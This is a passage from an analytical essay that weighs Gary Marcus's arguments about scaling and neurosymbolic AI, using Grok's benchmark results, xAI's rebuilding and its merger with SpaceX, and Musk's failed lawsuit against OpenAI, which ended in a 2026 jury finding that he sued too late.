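Getting three-quarters of the questions wrong seems inconsistent with being better than PhD level in everything, but Marcus was more interested in the shape of the chart. Grok's scores without tools, the lower set of points, rose as training compute increased and then flattened far below a perfect score. He took this as a sign that pure scaling was reaching its limits. The upper points were the scores with tools, and he credited the gap to symbolic methods, since a Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) follows explicit rules. On this reading, xAI spent heavily on scaling but got its biggest improvement from the approach Marcus had been recommending for thirty years.

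The flattening shows less than Marcus claims. Under a power law, each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, so a believer in scaling would expect the curve to flatten. To show that the law had broken down, Marcus would need evidence that the model's error fell by less than the law predicts. The chart plots exam scores instead, and he admits that the units on its horizontal axis aren't clear. He does have a good economic argument, which is that if every further improvement costs ten times as much as the last, scaling may stop being worth the money while it is still improving the models.

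The gap between the two sets of points is also hard to interpret, because xAI's figure combines code with web search. Nobody can tell from it how much of the 13-point gain came from symbolic computation and how much from looking things up. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the exam's organizers tried to limit the effect of search. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, checked each by hand and removed those with answers that were easy to find online. But a search can still supply a useful fact without supplying the answer. The comparison with o3 is also awkward for Marcus, because o3, his other example of a successful neurosymbolic system, scored slightly lower with its tools than Grok 4 did without any.

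It is also doubtful that running Python makes a system neurosymbolic in an interesting sense, though François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher whom Marcus quotes, says it obviously does. The neural network still determines what code to write and when, and uses the interpreter much as a student uses a calculator. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* contrasts this with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, which learned from synthetic problems written in a symbolic language. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, says in the article that simply ramming a symbolic engine and a neural network together is pointless.

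Marcus partly agrees. In his July essay, he writes that "bolting" code interpreters onto LLMs has value but may not lead to AGI, and that a neurosymbolic design is probably necessary but not sufficient. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church". That breadth makes the position easier to defend but harder to test. Marcus counts running a model many times and combining the answers as partly symbolic. By that definition, Grok 4 Heavy's extra points support his view, though xAI got them by using more compute.

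Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, raises a more fundamental objection. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten researchers' attempts to build human knowledge into AI. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more hand-built element is "probably a mistake." Marcus, who has never proposed giving up neural networks, replies that the industry's own products show otherwise. He points to successful hybrids such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025, the vast majority also said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

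The two men may disagree less about Grok 4 itself than it seems. Sutton objects to people writing their own knowledge of the world into a machine. A Python interpreter contains very little such knowledge, and when a model learns to use one, that still counts as learning.

Later scores on the exam are a better test of Marcus's reading. AnotherWrapper's *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first on August 20, 2026, with 59%. That is more than twice Grok 4's score without tools, and well above Grok 4 Heavy's score with tools and several agents. The curve on xAI's chart was therefore flattening below the limit of what a model can do without a code interpreter.

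The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 68%. It scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, a surprising gap if reasoning is the main weakness of neural networks.

None of this shows that pure scaling works, though, because newer models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and gets rewards for good answers, and on extra computing time for each question. Marcus suspects that developers also generate training data with symbolic rules, but the companies disclose too little to confirm or rule this out. A high score also does not amount to AGI. The exam's creators wrote, in a passage that the University of Sydney (2026) quotes, that high accuracy would not by itself suggest general intelligence or an ability to do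 research independently.

### The rebuilding of xAI

In March 2026, after most of xAI's founders had left, Musk said that the company was "not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations up. In the same week, Meta's latest model turned out to be good but not great. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus counted the two companies' efforts among the most expensive failed experiments in the history of science and took them as evidence that pure scaling had failed.

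Musk, however, was talking about a company. He didn't say that xAI had trained its models properly at great scale and found them disappointing, and Marcus's argument depends on that. The loss of most of the founders suggests a management problem, and later reports suggest an engineering one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, one of its giant data centers, to its others because of delays in the connection and mismatched chips. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in December that his team had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship. Grok's results are therefore a poor test of what more chips can do, because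 the company couldn't make full use of the chips it had.

Grok also improved quickly after March. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its index, which combines many tests, 23 points more than Grok 4.3. Some of the gain probably came from new expertise. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model the company trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools now owned by SpaceX.

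Scale seems to have helped too. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Grok 4.7 beat its predecessor on all seven tests in the company's table, and its score on a test of hours-long tasks in a computer terminal rose from 20.3% to 38%. SpaceXAI changed the model's size and training together, so the results can't be used to separate their effects, but nothing in the table suggests that making Grok bigger had stopped helping.

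Other companies are the strongest evidence against Marcus's reading. If Grok had stalled in early 2026 because scaling had failed, Anthropic and OpenAI, which also train very large models, should have stalled as well. They kept improving. In October Artificial Analysis retired 30 of its 70 research-level physics questions because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra got 72% on the other 40. (The models could run Python on this test, so Marcus can claim some of the credit.)

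Marcus had also underestimated reasoning models, which spend extra computing time on each answer. In February 2025 he expected them to help mainly with math and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. By August 2026 Grok 4.6's best results included office work and customer service. Marcus's complaint that these systems are unreliable has held up better than his account of why xAI struggled. Grok 4.6 had one of the two highest scores in a banking test but completed only about half of the tasks. In a private coding test, the best model produced changes that were good enough for a project's maintainer to accept in only 46% of cases.

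### Where Grok stands now

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, Grok was close to the top. Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). Its price per word of output was also less than a quarter of Opus 5's.

By SpaceXAI's own figures, in September Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 on four of seven tests and led on the other three, which covered software, electrical engineering and legal work. Its competitors then released stronger models. In Artificial Analysis's October ranking, which uses harder tests and a new scale, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Grok was seventh at best.

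Musk has accepted part of this. On November 10 a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Musk said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, 凤凰网 reports. He added that Grok 5 should overtake it, perhaps in two or three months. Versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing in early December. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2025 Musk had promised that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, with 6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That is twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4 had. In April he said that xAI was also training a model with 10 trillion. Musk still believes in scaling, and Grok 5 will be a better test of it than Grok 3 was, if SpaceXAI explains what else it changed.

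### The $250 billion purchase

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. The next day Marcus, in *Four theories about the SpaceX*–xAI merger, went through the possible reasons:

- Musk's own explanation was synergy between rockets, satellites, AI and X. Marcus made fun of it, and hoped that SpaceX wouldn't replace its navigation software with an LLM trained on posts from X.
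- WIRED suggested that Musk wanted a tighter grip on important technology. Marcus didn't doubt the wish but couldn't see how the merger helped.
- The Information saw a bet on data centers in space. Marcus thought that a joint venture would have been enough for that, and doubted that such data centers would be very profitable within a decade.
- Marcus's own theory was that the merger was a bailout, a way to get SpaceX's money to a company in distress.

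Marcus argued that xAI was burning cash and had no obvious business model. Grok had fewer users than ChatGPT and less prestige than Google's Gemini. He thought the price was absurd. The deal valued SpaceX at 60 times its 2025 revenue, which he considered optimistic, and xAI at about 1,000 times. He compared the deal to Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk chaired.

Some of the facts fit the theory well. Silverman (2026), in *Why Elon Musk's Latest Mega Merger Is Little More than Vaporware*, reports that xAI had been spending about $1 billion a month, and that SpaceX paid for it with $250 billion in new shares, which diluted existing investors. Musk ran both companies. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, points out that his announcement didn't mention Grok. But xAI wasn't about to run out of money, because it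 had just raised $20 billion, enough for 20 months at $1 billion a month.

The multiple of 1,000 is misleading. It implies annual revenue of about $250 million, which seems to exclude X, even though SpaceX was buying X too. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives revenue of $813 million for the AI business, including X, in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $3.3 billion, and a price of $250 billion would be about 77 times that. This is still very expensive, but not far from the multiple for SpaceX itself.

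A year later the same business had quarterly revenue of $7.56 billion, more than Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services brought in. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Grok, X and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google among the sources of that revenue. At $1.25 billion a month, the lease of Colossus 1 alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half the total. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX's filings also describe an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power from Colossus 2, the data center where SpaceX is training Grok 5. The agreement covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

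xAI therefore turned out to own something valuable, though it was the data centers more than the chatbot. Marcus was right that Grok didn't justify the price, but he overlooked what competitors would pay for the machines behind it. Their demand is also awkward for his view of scaling, because Anthropic and Google evidently think that more computing power is worth billions of dollars. (Some of it will go to serving customers rather than training larger models.)

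The results don't rule out a bailout either, since a company can need rescuing and later prove worth the money. SpaceX spent $16.44 billion on data centers and other capital investment for the AI business in that quarter, more than twice that business's revenue. The rest had to come from SpaceX's other businesses, its cash reserves or its investors, which is the kind of support Marcus thought the merger was meant to provide.

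## Why Marcus sided with Musk's case against OpenAI

Marcus thinks Musk is reckless with AI, but he agrees with him about OpenAI. He argues that OpenAI promised to be a nonprofit serving humanity and abandoned that promise, that Musk gave money and reputation because he believed it, and that the public would gain if a court enforced it. Marcus made this case when Musk first sued in 2024 and repeated most of it when the trial opened in 2026. OpenAI's own documents strongly support the claim that it made the promise, and support fairly well the claim that it abandoned it. The claims about Musk's motives and the benefit to the public are more doubtful.

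### From San Francisco to Oakland

Musk first sued in a state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. He accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to develop AI for the public's benefit and not for profit. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the agreement fictitious. Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June and sued again in federal court on August 5.

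He pleaded 26 claims in the federal case. By April 2026 four remained against OpenAI, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), and two of those were for fraud. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists only the other two as the claims that the jury considered:

- Breach of charitable trust. A charity must use donations for the purpose for which it accepted them. Musk said that OpenAI took his $38 million for nonprofit work and used it to build a business.
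- Unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Musk said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had grown rich from a charity.

Musk also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments violated any commitment.

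The charitable trust claim suited Musk better than the "Founding Agreement" because it didn't require a signed contract between him and OpenAI. He still had to show that he gave the money for a specific purpose, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he donated it without conditions, The Decoder reports. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial, according to Law360. The lack of a clear contract therefore weakened Musk's case without defeating it.

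The trial opened in Oakland on April 28. Gonzalez Rogers had divided it into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase. The jury's role was only advisory, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains.

### What OpenAI promised

In *The Irony and the Agony of Elon Musk's Lawsuit against OpenAI*, from March 2024, Marcus quotes the incorporation papers that OpenAI filed with California in 2015. They describe a nonprofit "organized exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes" and not for anyone's private gain. On its website that year, OpenAI said its goal was to advance AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's November 2023 tax filing still contained that phrase.

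*Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit*, which Marcus published as the trial began, includes a 2017 video in which Altman says that OpenAI is a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Marcus argues that OpenAI used this promise to recruit staff, attract donors and get tax-exempt status. Twelve former employees likewise told the court in April 2025 that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

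The promise to share technology was much weaker than the promise about profit. According to the incorporation papers, OpenAI would seek to release its technology as open source "when applicable", which gave the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI (2024) also published an email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, to which Musk replied, "Yup."

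### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

Marcus's evidence in 2024 was that OpenAI's homepage no longer mentioned the nonprofit, open source or freedom from the need for a financial return. He suggested that Musk's lawyers could present the changes as "consciousness of guilt". An edited web page is weak evidence of that, and Marcus acknowledged that OpenAI was still legally a nonprofit.

The changes to OpenAI's structure are better evidence. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company within the nonprofit that could pay investors a limited profit. On October 28, 2025, it completed a larger restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the corporation, and Microsoft received 27%.

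OpenAI says the nonprofit is still in charge. In May 2025 it dropped a plan to free the business from the nonprofit board's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and obtained changes before they approved it, including terms confirming the nonprofit's control. The foundation could also become very rich. It now owns about 22.5% of the company, and University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites an expected stock market value of up to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth up to $225 billion.

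This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI abolished its nonprofit, but it doesn't defend what Altman said in 2017. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to consider its shareholders, even if a charity appoints its board. The University of Western Australia article describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder, in which the foundation has control "in form". Marcus's criticism is well supported here, because OpenAI kept a nonprofit but did not stay free of the need to make money.

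### Whether Musk relied on it

Marcus wrote in 2024 that Musk had helped OpenAI mostly "on faith", presumably faith in Altman. OpenAI's published emails make this hard to believe, at least for the period after 2017.

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before OpenAI was announced. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline by OpenAI (2024), includes a November 2015 email in which he told Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. After a meeting with Musk in July 2017, Brockman reported him as saying that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be any longer. On September 15, 2017, Musk registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, as a possible new home for the project.

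The negotiations failed over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. OpenAI says in another commentary on the emails that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. When the other founders refused his terms, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, then left in February 2018. That December he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

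OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and those emails don't prove that Musk agreed to the structure it eventually adopted. By OpenAI's account, he said in 2017 that the nonprofit should continue in some form. A donor can also support one kind of for-profit arm and object to another. But Musk tried to set up and run a for-profit OpenAI, so he can't easily say that he gave his money because it would never be one.

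The emails damage Musk's case much more than Marcus's, because OpenAI also made its promises to California, the tax authorities and the public, and Musk could not release it from those by changing his mind. The emails even make Altman look worse, because they show him privately negotiating over who would get the shares in the same year that he was publicly explaining why OpenAI had no shareholders.

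### Whether the public would gain

Marcus wrote in 2024 that humanity would lose if the lawsuit failed, and in 2026 that the world would be better off if a court reversed OpenAI's move to for-profit status. He doesn't say much about what would happen next. OpenAI says it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while the founders had concluded they needed billions a year. Without investors, it would probably have become a much smaller laboratory, and Google and others would have kept building large models. Marcus may consider that a small loss, since he doesn't believe scaling leads to AGI. Someone who expects more from scaling has a harder choice, because a better-behaved OpenAI would probably have had less influence.

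A ruling against OpenAI could also benefit Musk, who owns xAI, a direct competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that the defendants said he sued to help xAI. OpenAI's lawyer also described the lawsuit as an attempt to harm a competitor (Ostrovsky, 2026). Under cross-examination, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" used distillation to build Grok, training it on answers from OpenAI's models.

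Marcus accepts that Musk's motives are suspect and that Musk's company, xAI, stood to gain. That self-interest doesn't affect whether OpenAI broke a promise, but it is more relevant to the choice of remedy. Musk wanted the court to keep jurisdiction over every future OpenAI product release, fundraising round and corporate transaction. An order that slowed OpenAI but not xAI would not obviously have made AI safer, given xAI's own record.

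The law usually leaves this kind of enforcement to public officials. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that California's attorney general refused in April 2025 to make Musk a relator, a private person who sues on the state's behalf. Six months later the same office approved the restructuring. The officials responsible for protecting the public's interest in the charity had examined the deal at length and chose to change it rather than stop it, though Marcus could fairly reply that they settled for too little.

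### The AGI clause

Marcus found one part of the 2024 case funny. Musk's complaint asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", a passage that a reader quoted under Marcus's first post on the case. Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so if the court had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its right to OpenAI's best model.

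Musk's argument depended on the claim that GPT-4 was close to AGI. OpenAI had spent years telling the public how close it was to AGI, but it now had a strong reason to argue in court that GPT-4 was not AGI. Marcus wrote that the company now needed skeptical experts to deflate its own hype. He was an obvious candidate because he has never thought GPT-4 was close to AGI, so on this claim his technical views put him on OpenAI's side.

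The difficulty came partly from the clause itself, which tied a very valuable license to a term that nobody could define precisely. This didn't matter in the end, because the AGI claim was not among those that went to trial, and in October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that Microsoft's rights also cover models developed after AGI.

### From no money to $134 billion

In March 2024, Marcus wrote that the lawsuit "isn't about money" and that Musk wasn't asking for any, but less than two years later Musk was asking for more than $100 billion.

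On January 16, 2026, Musk's lawyers told the court that he wanted disgorgement, which makes a defendant hand over wrongful gains. Their expert multiplied the current value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. That last number is easy to dispute, because by OpenAI's figures Musk gave less than a third of the donations. The Decoder puts the highest total at $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had given.

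The money was to go to Musk personally, and OpenAI's share was to come from the nonprofit. OpenAI's filing quotes the expert's testimony that all the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit. So for almost three months, the main remedy sought in a lawsuit about protecting a charity would have taken a great deal of money from that charity.

Musk reversed this on April 7, three weeks before the trial. He now wanted any gains, including Microsoft's, returned to the nonprofit, and his lawyer Marc Toberoff said Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself". Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo the October 2025 restructuring. These demands were much closer to what Marcus had always said the case was about. In his post from the trial's opening days, Marcus mentions the promise to give the proceeds away but not the earlier demand.

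OpenAI objected that in the new version Musk was suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the court had ruled in May 2025 that he had no standing to do. It also pointed out that he had not tried to stop the restructuring when it was about to close. Musk may therefore not have been entitled to ask for the remedy that best fitted Marcus's argument.

### The verdict

In the same post, Marcus warned that Musk seemed to be making the trial too much about himself, and that "he will lose" if it became a referendum on him instead of OpenAI's founders. Marcus hoped the lawyers would concentrate on OpenAI's pattern of behavior and say less about Musk's contributions.

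On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims the same day. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

The time limits were two or three years, depending on the claim (The Ringer, 2026). Because Musk sued on August 5, 2024, he needed to show that he had no reason to sue before August 2021 on some claims and August 2022 on others. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). OpenAI had publicly announced its profit-making arm in 2019, and Altman and the other founders said that Musk had known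 of their plans all along, PBS reports.

Musk said he lost trust in OpenAI in three phases. That is a believable account of how people come to feel cheated, but a risky one when the deadline for suing depends on a specific date. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had made the problem worse. Schizer said in a deposition that his concern was not the 2025 restructuring but "earlier" ones, which made it more likely that Musk had sued too late.

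Marcus's prediction came true only loosely. The jury decided the case on a question about Musk, but the question was what he knew and when, and nothing in the verdict shows that the jurors' opinion of him mattered. Better tactics would not have removed the timing problem. A trial that focused on OpenAI's long pattern of behavior, as Marcus wanted, could have given the jury even more reason to think that Musk should have sued sooner.

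Marcus responded the same day with a few lines titled *The AI trial of the century ends with a whimper*. He called the result "a procedural whimper" and pointed out that the jury never considered whether OpenAI's conduct was legitimate. The Decoder reports that jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so OpenAI cannot claim that the jury cleared it of breaking its promises. Marcus also wrote that nobody will ever know what the world would have been like if OpenAI had been forced to follow its original mission fully. A finding against OpenAI might not have answered that either, because the judge would still have had to choose a remedy.

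Musk called the decision "a calendar technicality" and said that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. The jury ruled on the timing. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and warned of a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. But the precedent is narrower, because the verdict doesn't make it lawful to convert a charity for private gain. The two attorneys general also still have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit.

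The appeal will be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" and suggested that Musk would struggle because the timing was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by May 26 his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on separate antitrust claims. On the day of the verdict, Swift pointed out that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make those claims easier to prove. If Musk wins the appeal, he will probably get only another chance to argue that OpenAI broke its promise.
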